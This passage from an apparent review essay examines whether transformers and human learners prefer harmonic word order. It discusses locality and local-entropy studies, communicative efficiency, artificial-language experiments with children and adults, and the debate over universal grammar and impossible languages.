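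The swap experiment can't show whether this happens, because its training text is full of direct evidence. The clearest sign that models use indirect evidence of this general kind comes from English sentences with two objects. Writers can choose between "gave the dog a bone" and "gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) describes small models that learned from text without any such sentences and still preferred the shorter phrase first.

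The researchers then reordered the phrases in all the training sentences by length. Models trained on text that put short phrases first had the usual preference, but it gradually disappeared as more of the text put long phrases first. The models had evidently applied a general pattern to a construction they had not seen. That pattern concerned length, so it is still unknown whether models do the same with head direction.

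A similar experiment on adpositions could work as follows.

1. Take ordinary English and a version with objects before verbs.
2. Remove every sentence with an adposition from both.
3. Add the same small set of adpositional phrases to both, half with the adposition before the noun and half with it after.
4. Train a model on each text and test whether it prefers "in Paris" or "Paris in".

If verb–object order is indirect evidence for prepositions, the first model should prefer "in Paris" more strongly than the second. Both texts would still contain other head-initial orders, such as auxiliaries before verbs, which might push both models toward prepositions, so the relevant measure is the difference between the two models. Parser errors could add noise to the second text, but there is no obvious reason why they would favour postpositions.

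### Locality

Languages with consistent word order tend to keep related words close together. The table shows the distances between related words in "looked at the old house" and three rearrangements, counting neighbouring words as 1 apart.

| Type | Example | Verb to adposition | Adposition to noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| VO, prepositions | looked at the old house | 1 | 3 |
| VO, postpositions | looked the old house at | 4 | 1 |
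| OV, postpositions | the old house at looked | 1 | 1 |
| OV, prepositions | at the old house looked | 4 | 3 |

The adposition is next to the verb in the two consistent orders, but the whole noun phrase comes between them in the two mixed orders. "Looked" makes "at" much more likely, so a learner that relies on nearby words loses a useful clue when the two are far apart.

In the example, the swap also raises the total distance across the two columns from 4 to 5 in the English-like order, but from 2 to 7 in the Japanese-like one. If distance alone mattered, the adposition swap should do more harm in Japanese. However, the perplexity difference was significant in English but not in Japanese, although one example sentence can't represent a whole corpus.

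Distance matters to a trigram model, an older kind of language model, because it predicts each word from the previous two and can't use a clue four words back. Clark and colleagues use this limit to explain why a trigram model did worse on reordered text in earlier work. A transformer has no such limit, and they write that the source of its preference for real word orders is unclear.

#### Local entropy

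Transformers nevertheless seem to have a bias toward local information. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measured how well nearby words predict the next one. Their measure, m-local entropy, is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for a predictor that knows only the m − 1 symbols before it:

H(m) = −Σ p(c) Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c).

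Here c stands for each possible sequence of m − 1 symbols, and y for each symbol that could follow it. With m = 4, the predictor uses the previous three symbols.

The experiment used about 200,000 sentences of newspaper English, around 5 million tokens, and 123 reordered versions of them. Every reordering was reversible and preserved sentence length, so total entropy stayed the same and only local entropy changed.

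| Version | 4-local entropy | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.92 | |
| Reversed | 2.98 | 2% |
| Shuffled in windows of three | 3.68 | 26% |
| Shuffled in windows of seven | 4.03 | 38% |
| Whole sentence shuffled | 4.60 | 58% |

Someya and colleagues trained LSTMs and small transformers on each version. The models did worse on versions with higher local entropy. At m = 4, local entropy accounted for about 92% of the variation in loss for both kinds of model. Reversal barely changes local entropy, which would explain why most studies find that it does little harm.

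Shuffling a sentence more thoroughly also breaks up more of its phrases, so models could do worse because of something that merely correlates with local entropy. Someya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on languages from 225 randomly built automata. Each automaton moves between a fixed number of states and produces a symbol at each step, with known probabilities, so the researchers could calculate exactly how far each model fell short of a perfect one. Models again did worse on languages with higher local entropy, but the correlation was weaker. At m = 4, the correlations in the nine groups of automata ranged from 0.39 to 0.85 for transformers and from 0.12 to 0.70 for LSTMs. Someya and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

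Calculating the local entropy of the swapped corpora would take little compute, since it only requires counting short sequences of words. If local entropy rose most in the versions that were hardest to learn, that would support the locality explanation. But parser errors would also raise local entropy, because misplaced words make nearby context less informative.

#### Languages with no local information

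McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built languages in which nearby symbols give no information. Each language has six letters, a to f, arranged in a circle so that a follows f. A stream consists of three-letter chunks, each starting at a random letter and following a fixed pattern. One stream might move forward one letter at a time, as in "abc", and another two at a time, as in "dfb".

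To make a sentence, the program takes one letter from each stream in turn, so the chunks "abc" and "dfb" become "adbfcb". The letter just before the first "b" is "d", which comes from the other stream and doesn't help predict it. The useful letter is "a", two places back. With three streams it is three places back, and so on. The control language places the same streams one after another ("abcdfb"), so that the useful letter is always the one just before.

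McInnerney and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on languages with one to eight uninformative letters before the useful one. All the models ended within 1% of the lowest possible loss, but those trained on the interleaved languages took longer, and the delay generally grew with the distance. They also spent long periods doing no better than guessing, which never happened with the controls.

The results differ from those of Someya and colleagues, whose models still did worse at the end of training. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that the results differ because links between words in real text are mostly short, so a model gets much more practice with short links than with long ones. In their own languages, every link has the same length. Links also cross each other in the interleaved languages but not in the controls, and this crossing might cause some of the delay.

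#### Masked models

McInnerney and colleagues repeated the experiment with a masked model, DeBERTa-v3, which learned the interleaved languages about as fast as the controls. This suggests that GPT-2's locality bias comes from having to predict each symbol from earlier ones only. But the two models also handle word positions differently, which could also explain the result. Two other masked models, BERT and RoBERTa, never did better than guessing on these languages, so masked models in general may not be free of the problem.

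The swap experiment gives a rough comparison because its masked model, LTG-BERT, is similar in design to DeBERTa. LTG-BERT's perplexity differences were weaker than GPT-2's. A locality bias that depends on predicting from left to right would have this effect.

The results on the changed order fit the locality bias explanation less well, because both kinds of model did worse on the altered versions. If the masked model has little locality bias, something else must explain its worse results, and errors in the rewritten sentences are an obvious possibility.

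Auxiliaries raise a similar problem. The English swap separates them from their verbs, so locality can explain why that version was harder despite having almost no errors. The Japanese swap keeps them next to their verbs, but the baseline models still did better. The Japanese version has more errors, which could explain that result.

### Communicative efficiency

Consistent word order may also make a language better for communication. Speakers benefit if sentences are predictable, and listeners benefit if sentences make their structure clear. These goals conflict, because a language with only one sentence would be perfectly predictable and useless. Hahn and colleagues combined them in a single score:

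efficiency = parseability + 0.9 × predictability.

Parseability is how much information a sentence gives about its syntactic tree. Predictability is the negative of the sentence's average surprisal. Both were estimated with neural networks.

Real grammars were significantly more parseable than random ones in 90% of the 51 languages, and every language did significantly better than its random versions on at least one of the two measures. Hahn and colleagues then searched for the most efficient grammars by starting from each language's real sentence structures and adjusting the word order to raise the score. For each language, they produced four grammars with verbs before objects and four with objects before verbs.

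All eight of the Dryer correlations tested, including those for adpositions, auxiliaries, copulas and genitives, appeared in most of the optimized grammars, although the score has no term for consistency. Optimizing for parseability alone or predictability alone did not produce all eight.

All the optimized grammars also placed related words closer together than the random grammars did. Hahn and colleagues found this surprising because their score includes no limit on memory, the usual explanation for why languages keep related words close. Short distances and consistent order could both be side effects of efficiency.

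However, the networks that estimated predictability may have added a memory limit of their own. They were LSTMs, and Ravfogel and colleagues found that recurrent networks of this kind can favour recent words. If the advantage of real word orders comes from such a bias, the result would partly restate the locality explanation. But Hahn and colleagues report that their findings don't depend on one particular language model or parser.

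Even if efficiency explains why languages are consistent, it may not explain why a model learns consistent ones better. GPT-2 is trained only to predict text, not to make a sentence's structure clear to a listener. Without parseability, which measures that clarity, the efficiency score did not produce all eight correlations. Efficiency is more likely to influence people, who may change their language over generations to make it easier to use.

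#### Spreading information evenly

Clark and colleagues studied another possible advantage, which linguists call uniform information density. Sudden peaks in surprisal may be hard for a listener, so a good language would spread information evenly over a sentence. Suppose "from" and "July" carry 3 bits each in "from July", while in "July from" the first word carries 5 and the second 1. One of Clark and colleagues' measures is the variance of surprisal within a sentence,

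variance = (1/N) Σ (surprisal of word − sentence average)²,

which is 0 for the first phrase and 4 for the second.

Clark and colleagues trained transformers on about 20 million words in each of ten languages and on reordered versions of the same text. Real word order spread information more evenly than reversed order in eight of the ten languages, including all those with SVO order. The exceptions, Turkish and Hindi, are SOV. They also tested two efficient grammars from Hahn and colleagues' study. In nine languages, the grammar that puts verbs before objects spread information more evenly than the one that puts objects first.

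This is weak evidence that evenness causes harmony. Both of those grammars came from a procedure that produces consistent orders, so they differ in the order of verb and object, not in whether other pairs match it. Clark and colleagues also tried five random grammars with no built-in correlations. Three tended to be less even than the real languages, but the other two were about as even.

Models predicted the reversed versions almost as well as real text in all ten languages, even where their information was clearly less evenly spread. So an uneven spread of information doesn't by itself make a language much harder for a transformer to learn.

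### Giving a model a bias in advance

Researchers can also try to give a model a bias and see how it changes learning. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on an artificial language for 500 steps, then on ordinary English for 25,000 steps. The artificial language had no words, only brackets and labels for nested phrases, agreement between subject and verb, and phrases that move to the front of a sentence. On average, the model needed 29% fewer steps in total to match one trained only on English.

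They compared it with a model whose early training used strings of brackets with no such linguistic structure. They then trained both on altered English and measured

selectivity = loss on altered text − loss on ordinary English.

On reversed English, selectivity was close to zero for the bracket model but clearly positive for the model with language-like early training, so the second model had acquired a preference for the normal direction. The early training made no clear difference on the other two alterations. Compared with English, every model had higher loss on shuffled text and lower loss on text with a word-counting rule.

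Reversal keeps the word-order correlations, so these results are not evidence of a preference for harmony. In the language-like strings, phrases always moved to the left, and Mita and colleagues think the model learned this direction from them. The method could still help test the causes discussed here. Researchers could give one model early training on strings with consistent head direction and another on strings with mixed directions, then train both on English with postpositions. If only the first model had extra difficulty, that would show that a learned expectation of consistency is enough to produce the effect.

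### Which causes can the evidence tell apart?

The evidence counts against the simplest versions of two explanations. A grammar description that is a few bits shorter can't explain a difference that lasts through most of training, and spreading information unevenly has little effect on how well transformers predict reversed text.

Locality, indirect evidence and shared mechanisms inside the network are harder to separate, because all three predict that consistent languages will be easier to learn. Swapping two pairs together would help to rule out rewriting errors, but it would not distinguish these three causes. For example, English with postpositions and objects before verbs gives "the old house at looked", which is consistent and also puts the adposition next to its verb.

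Varying the length of the noun phrase could distinguish the two explanations, locality and an expectation that adpositions will match verbs. When the noun phrase is a pronoun, the swap turns "looked at it" into "looked it at", so the verb and adposition go from 1 word apart to 2. With "the old house", they end up 4 apart. If locality is the cause, altered models should fall further behind their baselines as the noun phrase gets longer. Length should matter much less if the cause is the expectation about adpositions. Xu and colleagues' existing models and test sentences would be enough for a first attempt, but someone would have to check the sentences by hand, because the parser is more likely to make mistakes on longer phrases.

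## What do the results say about human learners?

People who learn small invented languages tend to prefer consistent word order, and children prefer it more strongly than adults. Xu and colleagues argue that a learner doesn't need inborn grammar to have this preference, because their models have a similar one even though nobody built any grammar into them. That conclusion follows if the models really have the preference, which is still uncertain. Even then, it wouldn't explain where the human preference comes from.

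### Experiments with invented languages

In *Learning biases predict a word order universal*, Culbertson, Smolensky and Legendre (2012) taught English-speaking undergraduates a language with ten nouns, five adjectives and five numerals. Every phrase had a noun and one modifier, so participants heard the equivalents of "vases blue" and "three vases" but never "three blue vases". They tested whether participants would prefer to put the noun on the same side of both kinds of modifier. Languages that do this are called "harmonic" in these studies. The table shows how common each combination of orders is, using counts from the World Atlas of Language Structures reported by Culbertson and Newport (2015) in *Harmonic biases in child learners*.

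| Combination | Example | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Both modifiers before the noun (harmonic) | blue vases, three vases | 227 |
| Both modifiers after the noun (harmonic) | vases blue, vases three | 443 |
| Adjective after, numeral before | vases blue, three vases | 149 |
| Adjective before, numeral after | blue vases, vases three | 32 |

Each of four groups heard one of these combinations in 70% of phrases and the opposite orders in the other 30%, at random. Learners often reduce random variation by using the majority order more than they heard it. Doing this for only some combinations suggests that they prefer those. The adults who heard mostly a harmonic combination used it about 80% of the time. Those who heard mostly the rarest combination did not increase its use, but shifted toward a harmonic one.

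Culbertson and Newport simplified the task for 48 English-speaking children aged six and seven. A cartoon alien taught them four nouns, three adjectives and three numerals in two 25-minute sessions on consecutive days. A blue "nerka", for example, was called a "bluth nerka" or a "nerka bluth". The majority order made up 75% of phrases.

Half the children heard mostly non-harmonic phrases, so if every child had followed the majority pattern, about 24 of the 48 would have ended up with a harmonic language. Instead, 40 did, 7 had a non-harmonic one, and one child had no clear preference. So at least 16 children switched from a non-harmonic majority to a harmonic pattern. They usually kept the adjective order they had heard and moved the numerals to match. The children used their preferred pattern about 85% of the time, even if they had heard part of it in only 25% of phrases. In a follow-up,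 *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development* (2017), Culbertson and Newport removed the random variation so that the children heard only non-harmonic phrases, but the children still produced harmonic ones.

### Could the preference come from English?

In *Substantive learning bias or an effect of familiarity?*, Goldberg (2013) accepted that people find one rule easier than two, but offered another explanation for the adults' particular difficulty with the rarest combination. English often puts an adjective after the word it modifies, as in "something blue", but almost never does this with a numeral. In a corpus of 450 million words, Goldberg found about 25,000 examples of "something" modified by a following adjective, and none of it modified by a following numeral. The adults may therefore have found "vases three" less familiar than "vases blue". The children had no special difficulty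 with the rarest combination, which would make sense if the adults' difficulty came from experience.

English speakers may expect adjectives and numerals to go on the same side of the noun because they do in English. In *A learning bias for word order harmony*, Culbertson, Franck and colleagues (2020) therefore tested 47 French-speaking and 43 Hebrew-speaking children. Both languages normally put adjectives after the noun and numerals before it, as in French *chaise rouge* ("chair red") and *deux chaises* ("two chairs"). If the children had carried over this pattern, they would have preferred a non-harmonic language.

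Of the 90 children, 71 preferred a harmonic pattern, 16 preferred a non-harmonic one, and three were undecided. In 15 of those 16 cases, the pattern matched the child's own language, so experience had some influence. Bilingual adults also preferred harmonic patterns, but the preference depended in complicated ways on which other languages they knew.

These results make it unlikely that the children copied their preference from the noun phrases of their own language. Experience could still have played a part, because French and Hebrew put verbs before objects and use prepositions. The children might have learned from verb and prepositional phrases that heads come first, and extended this to nouns. Of the 71 who chose a harmonic pattern, 46 put the noun first, as this explanation predicts, but it doesn't account for the 25 who put it last.

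### From noun phrases to verbs and adpositions

These experiments don't test the correlations that Xu and colleagues broke, because the five pairs in that study include neither adjectives nor numerals. Assuming the noun is the head of its phrase, the children preferred a consistent order within one kind of phrase, whereas Greenberg's correlations connect the orders of different kinds of phrase.

A few experiments come closer, including two in *A Cognitive Bias for Cross-Category Word Order Harmony*. One combined verb phrases with adpositional phrases, and the other combined verb phrases with adjectives and nouns. The second is a useful comparison because Dryer found no correlation between the order of verb and object and the order of adjective and noun. *Language structure reflects biases in pattern learning across domains and modalities* (Culbertson, Compostella and Kirby, 2024) summarises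 the research on adpositions. Learners taught that verbs come first assume prepositions, and those taught that verbs come last assume postpositions, whatever their native language.

However, Wang, Kirby and Culbertson's *The learning bias for cross-category harmony is sensitive to semantic similarity* (2023) reports mixed results from a series of such experiments. The preference depended on how similar the words were in meaning.

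Similarity of meaning could also produce the correlation between verbs and adpositions without any preference in learners. Adpositions often develop from verbs. In Yoruba, the verb *fi* ("take") became a preposition meaning "with" and stayed in front of its noun. A language that puts verbs before objects will therefore tend to acquire prepositions, even if its speakers could have learned postpositions just as easily. The two explanations are compatible, because words that learners see as similar may be more likely to turn into one another and to follow the same order.

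### Is the human preference specific to language?

Culbertson and Kirby (2022) tested whether people prefer consistent order in things other than language. In their study, *Syntactic harmony arises from a domain-general learning bias*, 74 adults learned meaningless strings of letters and 76 learned arrangements of shapes. If people do have this preference outside language, it probably doesn't come from a mental system that handles only grammar.

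Long strings, such as "nageng" and "shukoth", served as heads, and short ones, such as "bav" and "tuf", as dependents. Each of the two types of head had its own types of dependent. Participants saw 64 combinations and then chose between a correct combination and its reverse. The experiment had three conditions.

| Condition | What participants had to learn | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | one order for everything | nageng-bav, shokuth-tuf |
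| Non-harmonic across heads | one order for each type of head | bav-nageng, shokuth-tuf |
| Non-harmonic within heads | an order for each type of dependent | bav-nageng, ganeng-veb |

Participants were most accurate in the harmonic condition and least accurate in the last condition, with both letters and shapes. Culbertson, Compostella and Kirby found the same ranking in four experiments with 306 adults. These experiments also used patterns of sound and of vibrations on the thumbs.

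One rule is unsurprisingly easier to learn than two or four, and the researchers concede that the prediction may seem trivial. They argue that it matters because many linguists have explained harmony by rules specific to grammar. In the researchers' own account, a general preference for simplicity acts on categories that exist only in language, such as verbs and adpositions.

The experimenters made the categories obvious by using large shapes for heads and small ones for dependents. The resemblance between verbs and adpositions is less obvious, and a learner who doesn't group them together gains nothing from ordering them alike. The experiments show what people do once they have the categories, but leave open the harder question of why people would put verbs and adpositions in the same one.

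The results also cast doubt on whether people and models prefer certain word orders for the same reason. The best-supported explanation for the models is that they learn more easily from nearby words. But as Culbertson and Kirby point out, participants in the human experiments saw one short phrase at a time, so a noun was next to its modifier in every condition. People may also prefer to keep related words close together, but that can't explain why participants preferred some of these equally compact orders over others.

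### The existence-proof argument

Xu and colleagues offer their result as an existence proof, meaning an example that shows something is possible.

1. Transformers have no bias that is specific to language.
2. Transformers learn harmonic languages more easily than non-harmonic ones.
3. Therefore, a learner can prefer harmonic languages without a bias specific to language.

The results show what is possible but don't establish what happens in people. A calculator can add without fingers, which proves that addition doesn't require them, but many children still count on theirs. Xu and colleagues accept this limit and say they can't rule out a language-specific cause in humans, because models differ from people.

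#### Are transformers free of language-specific design?

The main evidence for the first premise is that transformers also work well on images and protein sequences. A design that suited only language would presumably fail on both.

Xu and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the transformer might have acquired preferences that suit language without anyone intending it. Engineers spent decades trying out designs for processing language and kept the ones that worked. Natural selection could have given people such preferences in a similar way.

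They reply that no part of the design implements any of the biases linguists have proposed for people, so the burden of proof is on the objector. They also cite research in which transformers favoured rules about the linear order of words over rules about phrases, the opposite of what one would expect from a learner with built-in grammar.

This is a good reply to the idea that transformers contain something like a rule about heads. It is a weaker reply to the idea that they have a milder bias, such as one toward nearby words, which may have helped the transformer design succeed on text. Whether such a bias counts as specific to language is partly a matter of definition. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, call a learner domain-general if its biases don't limit it to learning language. Transformers are domain-general by that definition, even if some of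 their biases happen to suit language well.

The first premise is therefore reasonable. Repeating the swap experiment with other kinds of network would make the argument depend less on the history of one design.

#### Is there an effect to explain?

The second premise is weaker. The altered models did worse on the changed order in all ten comparisons, but errors in the rewriting could explain some or all of the gap, and transformers trained on error-free artificial languages mostly showed no preference for harmonic word orders. These results don't yet provide the one clear example that an existence proof needs.

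Xu and colleagues also say that, even without proof, people who had dismissed general learning biases as an explanation for harmony in human languages should now take that explanation more seriously. How much more seriously depends on their starting opinion and on how closely models resemble people. It also depends on the errors, as a calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the human preference comes from a general bias, and an 80% chance that it is specific to language. They expect transformers to show the preference with a probability of 60% in the first case and 30% in the second. If an experiment finds the preference, Bayes' rule gives

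P(general | result) = (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 33%.

Now suppose there is also a 50% chance that rewriting errors would produce the same result on their own. The probability of the result rises to 80% in the first case and 65% in the second, because either a real preference or the errors would be enough. The calculation becomes

P(general | result) = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.65) ≈ 24%.

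The result is still evidence for a general bias, but it moves the estimate by only 4 percentage points instead of 13. Better controls would therefore strengthen the argument more than further debate about the nature of transformers would.

#### Does it confirm the human experiments?

Xu and colleagues also think their result supports the claim that people have a harmonic bias. They write that anyone who doubts the human experiments must now explain why models would have the bias and people wouldn't.

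A doubter can easily meet that challenge for now by pointing to the rewriting errors. The two sets of experiments also test different things. The children learned ten words and chose where to put adjectives and numerals, while the models learned from 100 million words and had to predict text in which a different set of pairs was reversed. The model experiments make up for the tiny vocabularies in the human experiments, but they can't confirm a preference about numerals.

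Another difference is that the children heard mixed input and could resolve it in either direction, whereas the models saw an almost completely consistent order and only had to learn it. A closer comparison would give the models mixed input too, for example English with 75% of its adpositions after their noun phrases. A model would be shifting toward harmony, as the children did, if it used postpositions less than 75% of the time in new text and a model trained on object-first English with the same mixture did not.

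### The case against models as learners

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in a 2023 *New York Times* essay that language models can tell us little about human language. In their view, people have a universal grammar, an inborn system that limits which languages they can learn. These limits would explain why languages resemble each other and why children, with fewer possibilities to consider, learn so quickly. They wrote that models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", and a system that could learn any language equally well would explain neither the limits nor the speed. Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa made a similar case the same year in the journal *Cortex*.

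Quanta Magazine's *Can AI Models Show Us How People Learn?* describes the experiment that Chomsky and his co-authors relied on in their essay. In 2020, Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers trained recurrent networks on ordinary English and on three impossible versions of it, including the partial reversal that Kallini and colleagues later reused. The networks trained on impossible versions were nearly as accurate on a grammar test in the language they had learned as the network trained on English.

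Later experiments with transformers found that some impossible languages are harder to learn than ordinary ones. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell argue that a model's successes in such tests are stronger evidence than its failures. They expect models to find some languages hard, because the "no free lunch" theorems imply that a learning method that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. But if a model can learn even one language that people can't, they conclude that it doesn't learn as people do.

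They add that models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do, as one would expect of a learner without inborn limits. They think a recent attempt to give models something like a universal grammar did little to reduce this need. They also find it hard to see the results of the swap experiment as a problem for Chomsky, because models learned some of the implausible languages easily and Xu and colleagues admit that errors might explain the rest.

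Bowers and Mitchell's asymmetry argument works against anyone who claims that a language model is an adequate theory of how people learn. Xu and colleagues don't make that claim, and their existence proof doesn't need it. Bowers and Mitchell even support the proof's first premise, that models lack the inborn linguistic biases people have. If a learner without those biases did prefer harmony, the biases wouldn't be necessary for that preference. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether the swap experiment found a real effect, which better experiments could settle.

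### Should a model fail where people fail?

Futrell and Mahowald argued in an earlier article that language models can inform linguistics without replacing its theories. Bowers and Mitchell's paper was one of many commentaries on that article, and *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* is the reply to them.

Part of the disagreement is about the facts. Bowers and Mitchell write that Kallini and colleagues found only two impossible languages harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote that study, reply that every impossible version was harder. Both descriptions have some basis, because the impossible versions ranged from much harder than English (random shuffles) to slightly harder (full reversal).

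Futrell and Mahowald mainly argue that a model can be informative without failing on every impossible language. They agree with two other commentators, Julie Kallini and Christopher Potts, that researchers should ask which languages a model learns easily or with difficulty, and what this pattern reveals about the biases that help with language. In neural networks, these biases look more like soft preferences than strict limits. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that people's inborn biases may be softer than linguists assumed and that some may not be specific to language, but they don't conclude that people have none.

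They also question whether people would pass the test. They write that in a 2003 brain-imaging study by Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Xu and colleagues cite the same study as showing that impossible languages activated the brain's language areas less than ordinary ones did.

Both findings can be true. People may have learned the impossible rules through general reasoning instead of whatever they normally use for language. Chomsky's supporters could then say that the brain processes possible and impossible languages differently, even though people learn both with similar accuracy. This would also weaken the evidence from models, because a model's accuracy on an impossible language doesn't show whether it learned that language the same way as an ordinary one.

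Futrell and Mahowald's approach also has a weakness. If every pattern of success and failure is informative, it is hard to say what result would count against using models to study people. The obvious candidate is a mismatch with human learning, for example if models easily learned languages that people find hard. Researchers would need to test people and models on the same languages to check this, but there are no human results for most of the impossible languages in these studies.

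### Why rare languages are a different test

People can also learn non-harmonic languages, so a model that learns one isn't doing something beyond human ability, and the dispute over impossible languages doesn't apply directly to the swap experiment.

| | Non-harmonic language | Impossible language |
|---|---|---|
| Human learners | children learn languages like this | no known community speaks one |
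| If a model learns it | the model is like people in this respect | the model may be unlike people |
| If a model can't learn it | the model is unlike people | the model may be like people |

For the swap experiment, the useful comparison is between the strength of the preference in models and its strength in people.

The human preference hardly shows in natural conditions. Culbertson, Franck and colleagues searched recordings of French-speaking children aged one to three for nouns with numerals or adjectives. The children made no order errors in 258 phrases with numerals and six in 704 phrases with adjectives, all six by the same child. Yet French-speaking children aged six and seven, who had long since mastered the French mixture of word orders, avoided it in an invented language. Culbertson and Newport suggest that the preference shows up mainly when the input is inconsistent, for instance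 when a child hears two languages with different orders.

The swap experiment is also a narrow test of universal grammar. Any universal grammar has to allow Persian, which is non-harmonic, so it can't forbid non-harmonic languages. The version Chomsky developed in the 1980s and 1990s included a "head parameter", a single setting that determines whether heads come before or after their complements. If models prefer harmony without such a setting, that weakens one reason to believe that people have one. It doesn't count against universal grammar in general, because some of its supporters have already questioned whether the head parameter is necessary, as Xu and colleagues note.

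A preference too weak to delay any one child could still make a type of language rare. Culbertson and Newport and Xu and colleagues both point to research suggesting that small biases add up over many generations. In a simple model, mixed languages become harmonic at a rate *a* and harmonic languages become mixed at a rate *b*. The proportions stop changing when the two flows are equal:

a × (number of mixed languages) = b × (number of harmonic languages).

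In Dryer's counts for verbs and adpositions, 928 languages are harmonic and 56 are mixed. If those proportions are stable, *a* must be about 17 times as large as *b*. Both rates could still be tiny. For example, the proportions would hold if 1% of mixed languages became harmonic each century and 0.06% of harmonic languages became mixed. The rates also reflect contact between languages and the tendency of verbs to turn into adpositions, so the factor of 17 doesn't measure how strongly learners prefer harmony.
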